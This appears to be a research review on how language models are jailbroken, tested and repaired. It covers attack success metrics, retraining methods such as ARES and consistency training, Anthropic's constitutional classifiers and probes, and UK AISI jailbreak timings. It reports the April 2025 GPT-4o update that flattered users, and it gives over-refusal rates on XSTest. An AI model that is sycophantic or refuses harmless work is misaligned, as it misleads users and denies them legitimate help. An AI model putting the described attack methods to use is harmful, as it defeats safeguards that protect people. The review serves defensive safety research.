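Success rates also varied widely between attacks, from 1.0% to 79.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A real attacker would look for whatever works best. The most successful attack on each model reached 64.0% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 68.5% on o1-mini and 79.5% on Claude, so by that standard Gemini did better than the two models ranked above it. Developers had replaced all of these models by late 2026, so the figures are better evidence about how to test than about current products, whose record depends heavily on added filters.

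### Why success rates from different studies don't match

Llama 2-Chat 7B resisted the first 100 steps of an automated search in one study, while the same class of attack succeeded on 65.6% of one set of requests in another. The results could both be correct because the studies used different requests and measured success differently. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, while Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard on answers of at most 64 tokens. One group reported the success rate, and the other reported the increase over a model's rate without an attack.

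Each of these choices can change the result considerably. In one study, changing only the requests raised the search's success rate on Llama 2-Chat from 36.5% to 65.6%. The model that Su and colleagues trained with ordinary preference optimisation gave harmful answers to plain requests 27.5% of the time on HarmBench and never on AdvBench. A success rate therefore depends partly on how easily the model detects that the requests are harmful.

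The number of attempts matters just as much. Kapoor and colleagues drew 100 answers for each of the 18 templates, giving an attacker 1,800 tries per request, and counted a request as broken if any answer was harmful. By this measure, three of the four models failed on every request. But an attack that works only 0.13% of the time would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,800 tries. A study that allows one try per request could report a success rate of almost 0% for the same model and attack.

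Chance also affects the results when an attack uses random search. One automated method achieved 95% success on Vicuna 7B in its designers' tests, but when Meade and colleagues ran it three times on their own requests, it averaged 33% and the runs varied widely. Attacks with the same success rate can also require very different amounts of effort. On Llama 3 8B, the attacks that Xu and colleagues tested used between about 900 and 444,000 tokens.

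Chouldechova and colleagues (2026), whom Kapoor and colleagues cite, point out that attack success rates shift when the judge, the budget or the assumed powers of the attacker change. A fall from 60% in one paper to 20% in another therefore can't show that a training method works. Showing that requires a single study that tests the model before and after the training change, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts, and lets the attacker adapt to the new version.

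## Retraining after new attacks, and what retraining can break

When attackers find a prompt that training did not cover, the developer can train the model to resist it. The repair usually follows a cycle:

1. Red teamers, outside researchers or users find prompts that draw harmful answers.
2. The developer collects more examples of the attack, has people or models label the answers, and obtains the answers the model should have given.
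3. The developer retrains the reward model, the policy or both on these examples, mixed with ordinary data to preserve other skills.
4. Testers repeat the attack on the new version. They also check its older defences, its general abilities and its answers to harmless requests.
5. Attackers look for prompts that work on the new version, and the cycle starts again.

Anthropic's weekly retraining in 2022 had a different purpose, which was to keep the reward model accurate on ordinary answers.

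### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Microsoft described its version of the cycle in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). Phi-3 is a family of small open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters. The training team added safety examples to supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, tested several candidate models, and passed the best to a separate red team. The red team's findings guided the next round of training. According to *PyRIT* (2024), which describes the red team's software, companies often go through such a cycle before releasing a model.

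The software did much of the attacking. It sent prompts, applied known disguises, scored the answers and ran whole conversations with GPT-4 as the attacker. People checked the scores, corrected any mistakes, and carried out by hand the conversations that build gradually to a harmful request. For Phi-3.5, which handles more languages, Microsoft had fluent speakers attack the model in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English. The red team also considered things that are hard to score automatically, such as whether a conversation would make a user uncomfortable. Models can write variants of an attack and matching refusals, but people still have to decide what counts as harmful and whether a model is good enough to release.

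Several rounds of this cycle reduced harmful answers by 75% on average. Microsoft measured the reduction on prompts from its own red team, so it is better evidence about known attacks than about new ones. Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model, resisted common jailbreaks but still produced hate speech, fake news, and violent and sexual content in role-play conversations in all four languages.

The Phi-3 models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, the collection of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, Phi-3-medium refused 12.4% of the safe prompts and 79% of a matching set of unsafe ones. Llama 3 8B refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts, 81.5%, but only 2.4% of the safe ones, so a model can reach this level of safety with far fewer false refusals.

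### Why a repair may not cover the next attack

A model trained on examples of one attack may learn to refuse based only on a feature those examples share, such as a fictional setting. It can then comply with the same harmful request when it is framed differently, and refuse a harmless request for a story.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model by the same procedure, one on attacks that another model had found by trial and error and the other on attacks of a single known kind. Across five established kinds of attack, the average harmfulness score fell by 43.2% for the first copy and 28.6% for the second. However, the first copy failed to answer more than half of the safe prompts in XSTest.

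Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReSI* that safety training on one checkpoint, a saved version of a model, doesn't necessarily protect later ones. Further training for another purpose can undo it, just as six updates on harmful examples removed most of Llama 2-Chat's refusals. Developers therefore need to keep their old attacks and run them against every new version.

### ARES: repairing the reward model first

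Retraining only the policy can fail if the reward model has the same blind spot. If the policy complies with a disguised harmful request and the reward model gives its answer a high score, reinforcement learning makes the harmful answer more likely. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that looks for cases where both models fail and repairs the reward model before the policy.

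Their policy was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model they had trained for helpfulness with ordinary RLHF. The reward model had 4 billion parameters. The attacker was an 8-billion-parameter model that other developers had modified to stop it refusing requests. It wrote disguised harmful requests, each with one harmful answer and one safe answer.

The researchers tested the policy and the reward model separately on each request. A judge model rated the policy's own answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (extremely harmful), while the reward model scored the attacker's two prepared answers. The results determined how the researchers used each failure:

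| What failed | Policy's answer | Reward model's score for harmful answers | Used to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | Safe | High | Reward model |
| Policy only | Harmful | Low | Policy |
| Both | Harmful | High | Reward model, then policy |

The reward model trained on pairs of safe and harmful answers, general helpfulness data, and examples meant to prevent false refusals. The policy then trained against the updated reward model with reinforcement learning, using the prompts it had failed on.

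The table compares the result with the policy before any safety training and with a policy given the same two-stage training on about 10,800 general safety comparisons. ARES used 4,000 examples of its own. StrongREJECT, like HarmBench, is a public collection of harmful requests.

| Test | Before safety training | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
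| Safe answers, StrongREJECT | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80% | 77% | 82% |

Repairing the reward model seems to have helped. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy, using 3,000 successful attacks, it gave safe answers to 86% of HarmBench requests. When they repaired the reward model too, the figure was 91%, with only 2,000 examples. The side effects were small only because of the extra data. The false-refusal rate would have been 19% instead of 10% without the examples meant to prevent false refusals, and the general-knowledge score fell from 56% to 51% without the general helpfulness data.

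The researchers tested the model on requests from HarmBench and StrongREJECT that the ARES attacker hadn't written. They didn't test long conversations, and they say the method isn't designed to stop attacks that automatically search for text to add to a request.

When Liang and colleagues ran the attacker again on the repaired model, the share of attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. The attacker adapts somewhat, returning more often to subjects and disguises that have worked. But it chose from the same list that had supplied the training data, so the 4.3% doesn't show how well the model would resist a different attacker. They found that many of the remaining failures involved ambiguous requests, and argue that training these away would make the model refuse too much.

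Nobody had to find or label the attacks by hand. Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. Finding the 4,000 examples took nine hours on eight GPUs. Meta's red teamers found 1.8 failures an hour in an early Llama 2-Chat. At that rate, people would need about 2,200 hours to find as many examples, though the small Qwen model was probably much easier to break. People wrote the list of subjects and disguises, so the system automates the search within known categories more than the discovery of new ones. Further rounds would also be slower, because at a success rate of 4.3%, each new failure takes about fifteen times as many attempts to find as before.

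### Lifelong safety alignment: training the attacker too

A fixed attacker soon runs out of attacks that work, so Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained the attacker and the defender in turn for two rounds in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*.

The attacker was a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. GPT-4o extracted attack strategies from ten research papers to give it a start. The defender was RR, an open model that other researchers had already hardened against jailbreaks. Each round had two halves:

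1. The attacker tried to draw harmful answers to requests from a pool of 4,000, studying its failed attempts before trying again. It then trained on its successes, while the defender stayed fixed.
2. The defender trained on the attacks that had succeeded, each paired with a refusal written by Llama 3 8B, and on 20,000 ordinary conversations to keep it helpful. The attacker stayed fixed.

The defender's training was supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model. Each round started from the original defender, to reduce the chance of losing earlier skills. Meta had similarly restarted its training of Llama 2-Chat.

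Wang and colleagues tested each stage on 100 new harmful requests. They gave the attacker eight tries at each request and counted a request as broken if any try worked.

| Attacker | Defender | Requests broken |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Original | 55% |
| After one round | Original | 73% |
| After one round | After one round | 4% |
| After two rounds | After one round | 9% |
| After two rounds | After two rounds | 7% |

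The defender improved far more than the attacker. Fictional scenarios and role play fell from about a quarter of the attacker's successful strategies in the first round to less than 5% in the second, when abstract technical language and indirect questions became the most common.

The training helped less against attacks from outside this contest. The researchers tested five kinds that were not among the ten papers, and the original defender already resisted four of them almost completely. The fifth, an established method that adapts its prompts to the target, succeeded 100% of the time against the original defender, 96% after one round of training and 38% after two. By comparison, the first round cut the contest attacker's success from 73% to 4%. The fifth attack's rates come from the stricter of two ways of judging an answer. Under the other, the original defender resisted most of these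 attacks.

The attacker's training, by contrast, carried over to another target. Its success rate against LAT, a second hardened model that was not used in the training, rose from 39% to 60% over the two rounds. A developer who builds such an attacker therefore has to keep it secure.

The average score for general ability hardly changed, going from 56.2% to 56.3% after two rounds, but scores on individual tests changed a lot in both directions. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 68.5% on school mathematics and from 60.1% to 54.1% on a test of following instructions. The score on one programming test fell by 6.6 points, while the score on another rose by 14. Wang and colleagues also included XSTest in the defender's training data, so it was no longer an independent test of false refusals.

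The rounds needed no human labels. Llama Guard and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged the answers, with the Qwen model used in place of human evaluators because there were too many answers for people to read. But the attacker started from strategies that human researchers had found and published. It then devised some that were not in the ten papers, including one that resembled a known class of attack spread over several questions.

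### Consistency training: the same answer to a disguised request

ARES and lifelong alignment both need an example of a good answer for each attack. Consistency training instead gets the right behaviour from the model itself. If a model refuses a plainly worded harmful request, the developer can train it to react the same way when the request is disguised.

The simplest version records the model's refusals of plain requests, then uses supervised fine-tuning on this fixed set of answers to teach the model to refuse disguised versions of those requests in the same way. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) compared this with a version that trains the model on answers it writes during training.

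They start with two copies of a model. The teacher stays fixed and sees the plain request, x. The student sees the disguised request, x′, and writes an answer. For each token yₜ of that answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

δₜ = log π_student(yₜ | x′, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Training makes a token less likely when δ is positive and more likely when it is negative. Suppose the disguised request leads the student to open with a complying word, to which it gives a probability of 60%. The teacher, given the plain request, assigns that word 1%. Then δ is log(0.6/0.01), or 4.1, and training strongly lowers the word's probability. If the student instead opens with a refusing word, to which it gives 30% and the teacher gives 95%, δ is −1.2, and training raises the word's probability. The average of δ over the student's answers measures the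 KL divergence between the two copies, so training moves the student's behaviour on disguised requests towards the teacher's on plain ones.

The student keeps writing new answers as it changes, so the teacher corrects the student's current mistakes. Developers want on-policy comparisons for a reward model for the same reason. The teacher can also correct a harmful answer partway through, and ordinary refusal examples never show this kind of correction.

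Han and colleagues trained three open models on 100 harmful requests, each paired with a disguised version, and tested them on 100 others. On a fixed set of disguised requests, both methods cut the attack success rate from 32–38% to 4% or less.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished model. Each attacker could make up to 40 attempts, in eight sessions of five, at each of 83 harmful requests kept out of its training, and could revise its prompts after seeing the target's replies. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded and how the models scored on three tests of ability.

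| Model and training | Requests broken | Science questions | Mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 95% | 40.9% | 89.2% | 84.3% |
| Fixed answers | 16.9% | 39.4% | 87.6% | 45.3% |
| On-policy | 0% | 43.4% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 100% | 57.1% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Fixed answers | 12.0% | 16.7% | 57.4% | 76.9% |
| On-policy | 1.2% | 37.9% | 59.2% | 76.2% |
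| gpt-oss-20b, original | 94% | 62.6% | 90.6% | 74.1% |
| Fixed answers | 0% | 3.5% | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| On-policy | 0% | 57.6% | 88.4% | 62.1% |

This is the most demanding test of adaptation in the three experiments, because each attacker trained against the repaired model. With 83 requests, a result of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The test is also narrow, because the attacks in training were all role play and invented scenarios, and the attacker learned from examples of the same kind. Han and colleagues didn't test other classes of attack, such as automated searches for a string of text or requests in other languages.

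The minimal loss of ability claimed in the paper's title holds for gpt-oss-20b's mathematics but not for Qwen3-8B, which lost 19 points on science questions and 22 on mathematics. All three models lost between 8 and 16 points on following instructions. On-policy training usually did much less damage than training on fixed answers, which left gpt-oss-20b nearly unable to do any of the tests.

The method doesn't need people to write or compare answers, and the disguised requests can come from public collections or another model. But somebody first has to find the new kind of disguise, and the method works only if the model already refuses the plain request. Han and colleagues didn't compare it with RLHF or direct preference optimisation, so it's unclear whether it works better than either.

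### Choosing a repair automatically

These experiments used different training methods, and the best one may depend on the model and the attack. Zheng and colleagues automated this choice as well. In each round, their system attacks the current model with three automated methods and collects the attacks that succeed. It tests combinations of attacks and training methods in small trials, then runs the most promising ones in full and adjusts the mix of data. A candidate model passes only if it is safer, still follows instructions, and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The system attacks the safest passing candidate in the next round, or stops if none passes.

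The limits on lost ability are relative to the original model, not the model from the previous round, which matters when a developer makes many repairs. If the limit instead allowed a loss of 2 points from each round to the next, the model could lose 10 points over five rounds without ever failing the check.

Zheng and colleagues tested four models with an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation and was kept out of training. Its average success rate fell from 86% to 31% after automated repairs. The same attack succeeded 57% to 85% of the time against the leading commercial and open models they tested, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Opus 5. Automated repairs can therefore partly protect a model against an unfamiliar kind of attack.

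A check like this protects only the abilities it measures. Meta's researchers happened to read Llama 2-Chat's poems, which is how they noticed that it had lost its skill at rhyming. In 2025, OpenAI missed a much more serious change.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please users by agreeing with or flattering them. Han and colleagues reduced one form of it with the same consistency training they used against jailbreaks. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, their three models chose it 15.4% of the time on average before training and 8.1% after. Retraining can also make a model more sycophantic.

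On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update went through the same kind of retraining and tests as a repair for an attack, though it was not one.

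OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

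A small change of weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins 0.66 to 0.50. If each signal has half the weight, the flattering answer wins 0.65 to 0.60, and reinforcement learning starts to favour flattery.

### Why the tests missed it

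Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it was not on the testers' list of things to look for, and no test in the release process measured it.

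The company trusted the user trial over the experts' unease, and later called that the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check on this update because it measured whether people liked the answers, which the new training signal also rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. An independent test would have had to measure something else, such as whether the model still told users when they were wrong.

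In its first account, OpenAI gave a related explanation, that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. A person who rates one answer at a time may enjoy being praised but lose trust in the model over weeks of use.

### Withdrawing the update, and the checks OpenAI added

OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering version was fully available for about two days before the first correction, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

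The company could act this quickly because it ran the model on its own computers and had kept the earlier version. Changing the system prompt also required no training.

OpenAI then promised several changes to its release process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy.
- Problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability could block a release, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions and the user trials looked good.
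- Some updates would first go to volunteers who had agreed to give direct feedback.
- Expert testers' hands-on impressions would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Announcements would describe known limitations, including those of small updates.

The second change addresses the mistake most directly, since some testers had noticed that something was wrong. A sycophancy test will catch a repeat of this failure, but the next retraining may disturb a behaviour that no test covers. OpenAI acknowledges that some problems will appear only in real use.

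### How often developers retrain, and what a round costs

No leading developer appears to have published how often it retrains released models for safety, or what each round costs. The closest figure on frequency comes from OpenAI, which made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its May 2024 launch, about one every ten weeks. Those updates focused on personality and helpfulness, so they don't show how often the company retrained in response to attacks.

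Microsoft's red team spent two weeks attacking Phi-4, a later model, and the developers then ran further rounds of safety training, according to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). Developers rarely publish such figures, and this report doesn't give the number of red teamers or rounds. If ten people had worked full-time, they would have spent 800 hours. That would cost $80,000–160,000 at $100–200 an hour, the market rate for red teaming in 2025.

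Computing cost far less in the academic experiments. One pass of ARES took 13 hours on eight GPUs, or 104 GPU-hours, which would cost about $200 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. But its policy had only 1.7 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger.

Testing can also take longer than the repair. Han and colleagues trained their three models by the on-policy method in about 16 hours. Training the nine attackers for the adaptive test, one for each row of their results table, took about 45 hours, and running the attacks and the tests of ability took another 23.

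## Released models: added filters and how long safeguards hold

Commercial chatbots have defenses beyond the model's own training. OpenAI describes three layers of protection for its 2026 models: refusals learned in post-training, safety classifiers around the model, and later efforts to detect and disrupt misuse. Some companies also ban users who repeatedly attack the model.

If training stops 80% of attacks and a classifier stops 90% of the rest, only 2% get through, but an outsider who measures that 2% can't tell how much each layer contributed. Account bans add protection that success rates don't capture, since an attacker who loses an account after a few attempts can't make the hundreds of tries that some academic tests allow. The layers also interact. OpenAI treats accounts it considers higher risk more conservatively, so the same prompt may get different results for different users.

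A commercial system's resistance to attack therefore can't be credited to RLHF alone. Separating the effects of the layers requires switching some of them off, which usually only the developer can do. Anthropic has done this and published the results.

### A filter trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. Both are language models fine-tuned for this task.

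Their training starts from a constitution, here a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the chemical-weapons version, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and scaling up production of restricted chemicals is forbidden. The permitted categories help to limit false refusals. The researchers turn the list into training data as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful writes prompts across all the categories, with harmless and harmful answers.
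2. Other programs multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known kinds of jailbreak.
3. A model writes further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The researchers add harmless conversations collected from contractors.

To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new data, without having to collect thousands of human labels.

The output classifier has to work on unfinished answers, because users see the text as the model produces it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Its training loss is

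loss = λ × (next-token loss) − Σₖ log p(correct label | first k tokens)

The first term, weighted by λ, is ordinary text prediction, which helps prevent overfitting. The sum covers every position in the answer. If the classifier gives a harmful answer a 20% probability of being harmful after ten tokens and 90% after fifty, those two positions add 1.61 and 0.11 to the loss. In use, the system stops the answer as soon as the estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold.

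### Attacking the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and estimates that 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all dangerous questions in a subject. A person without expertise would need reliable answers to many such questions. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a full answer to each step of a process, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting full answers to all of ten steps is 0.6%.

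The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten target questions, even at half the detail of a model without safeguards. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports. Many of the partial successes exploited the automatic grading, for example with very long answers, and were probably less useful than their scores suggest.

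Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties, or about $20 per hour of attack. That is far below the market rate of $100–200 per hour for red teaming, because a bounty pays mainly for results.

This version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. The test shows that a very strict filter can withstand a lot of skilled effort to break it, but not that a filter people would tolerate can withstand as much.

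### How much the filter added

To separate the layers, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the red teamers' prompts against four systems.

| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Model trained only for helpfulness | about 16% |
| Model with harmlessness training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

Harmlessness training lowered the rate of harmful answers by only 2 percentage points, while the classifiers eliminated nearly all the rest. But the prompts came from people trying to beat a system that already included both, so they probably include few of the plain requests that training stops easily. Many prompts had also been watered down to get past the filters, which is why even the model without safety training gave few harmful answers. The table is good evidence that the filters stopped attacks that training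 missed, but it understates how much training helps against less determined users.

Anthropic then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless topics. Automated attacks seeking chemical-weapons information succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its training alone, and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the table because the researchers kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training. The test attacks used techniques that were not in the classifiers' augmented training data.

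The filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the system also took 23.7% more computing, an overhead that recurs with every conversation.

### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing broke the older design. In 695,000 attempts, red teamers found 13 high-risk flaws, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in enough detail. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours' work. The main weakness was that neither classifier checked the whole exchange. Some attacks hid a request in harmless material, and others disguised the answer so that it made little sense without the prompt.

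Such attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore get worse information, though how much worse varies a lot between attacks.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and answer together. This "exchange classifier" cost 50% more to run, so the researchers added a cheap first stage to decide which conversations needed it. In the final version, that stage is a linear probe, which calculates a score from the main model's own internal activations:

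z = W · ψ + b

Here ψ is the list of activations at a token, and W and b are numbers learned in training. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 46 layers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

A harmful answer often opens with harmless text, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that opening as harmless. The researchers therefore average the score over 16 tokens and give each position t this weight in the loss:

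wₜ = e^(zₜ) / Σₛ e^(zₛ)

If an answer had only two positions, with average scores of 2 and −2, the first would receive 98% of the weight. This method therefore gives little weight to harmless-looking openings and heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless answer.

When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the classifier. The table compares the designs, with the older system's running cost set at 100.

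| Design | Running cost | High-risk flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computing, but it had so few failures that its gain in robustness over the middle two designs is uncertain. If its true flaw rate were the same as the exchange classifier's, a test of 198,000 attempts would still find at most one flaw about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest design's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time.

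Red teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to find. None of their attacks got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. The bounty programme had also produced no such attack on the third design. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that design, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak doesn't show that none exists.

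### Updating a filter instead of retraining the model

New attacks keep appearing, so how quickly a developer responds matters as much as the filter's strength at launch. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed watching for new jailbreaks and blocking each whole class after seeing only a few examples. The work involved Anthropic researchers, and three of its five authors also worked on Constitutional Classifiers.

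They tested six classes of attack on GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with Meta's Llama Guard 2 as an input filter. For each class, they took one successful attack and had another model attempt 1,000 variations on it. They then fine-tuned the filter on these variations and on harmless prompts, setting its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same as before.

Attack success rates fell by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kinds and by 93.6% on modified versions that the filter had not seen. The average success rate across both test sets was about 1.3% when the researchers trained the filter on the full set of variations, compared with 12% when they repeated the original examples instead. The best alternative on familiar attacks, a set of automatically written text-matching rules, did much worse on the modified ones.

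Updating a filter leaves the main model's parameters unchanged, so it can't cause the losses in mathematics or the flattery that retraining has caused. The developer still has to check for new false refusals. According to Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning needs data and training for each model but adds little computing when the model runs, while many other defences add computing to every query. A filter is therefore better for urgent fixes, and retraining is worth the extra initial work when the protection has to work without a filter. Peng and colleagues didn't compare filters and retraining directly.

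Their approach also depends on the developer identifying harmful answers after sending them, which the experiment assumes is possible. That delay is acceptable if misuse takes many conversations, but not if a single answer can cause great harm. Attackers who know how the filter learns may also design attacks around it, and the fixed test sets couldn't measure this.

### How long expert attackers need

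The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests leading models in cooperation with their developers. Its most recent general survey, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, reports a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. Under these attacks, the systems gave forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similar model without safeguards.

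UK AISI measured how long an expert needed to break the protections against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. The earlier system took 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack, roughly 40 times the effort. UK AISI attributes progress in this area to added layers, including new safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

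Two systems don't establish a general trend, and the improvement was mostly in biology. In one example from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the same model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. More capable models weren't much more robust either. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in their robustness. According to UK AISI, the effort a company puts into its safeguards matters most.

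More recent tests have focused on help with cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. Penligent, a security company, cites OpenAI's system card as saying that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

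These hours measure the work of specialists with unusual access. According to OpenAI, UK AISI tested its biological safeguards with access to prototypes, models without some of their protections, and the reasoning of OpenAI's internal safety monitors. OpenAI also switched off some of its enforcement during testing. An ordinary attacker would probably need longer and might lose their account first. But automation could shorten the work. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

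### Results for 2026 models

Developers report robustness in system cards, but each company chooses its own tests. The table gives results from developers' publications and from one outside comparison.

| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks | Refused 91.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks through material the model reads while coding | 0.41% succeeded; 2.09% on Claude Opus 4.8 |
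| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic's assessment of jailbreaks | No evidence of one of critical severity |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks | In the cheaper half of four models tested |

OpenAI attributes Astra's higher refusal rate to new training techniques, so this row describes the model more than its filters. The share of jailbreaks that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also reports better resistance over long sequences of actions, based on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing.

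Digital Applied (2026) relays the coding result from Anthropic's system card. The result concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a file or web page that the model reads. The user may be the victim rather than the attacker, so the 0.41% doesn't measure whether Fable 5 refuses a malicious user.

The Gemini result comes from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which FAR.AI tested four models under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The costs varied more than a hundredfold, with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the cheaper models to break. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000, which would pay for 70 to 140 hours of red teaming at $100–200 an hour.

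GPT-5.6 Sol thus withstood attacks at that price even though it refused only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks. The two tests used different attacks, but the contrast suggests that much of its protection came from outside the model. OpenAI says it greatly strengthened the classifiers around GPT-5.6, then turned to training the model itself for Astra.

Anthropic's Fable 5 is its Mythos 5 model with added classifiers. Anthropic thought strong safeguards were necessary because such a capable model would be valuable to attackers, such as people who could profit from cyberattacks. When the classifiers detect cybersecurity work, the system sends the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8. A user whose harmless request triggers the filter may therefore get a weaker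 answer instead of a refusal.

These protections still cause false alarms. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and acknowledges that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless uses. The classifiers produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more readily than those on Claude Opus 5. Training involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports that on coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

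### Measuring the cost to the attacker

A test that allows ten attempts gives the same score to a model that complies on the first attempt and one that complies only on the tenth. It also treats attempts as equally expensive, although an automated search may run the target model more than a hundred times in one step. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead count the computing an attack uses. They approximate each pass through a model as

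operations = 2 × parameters × tokens

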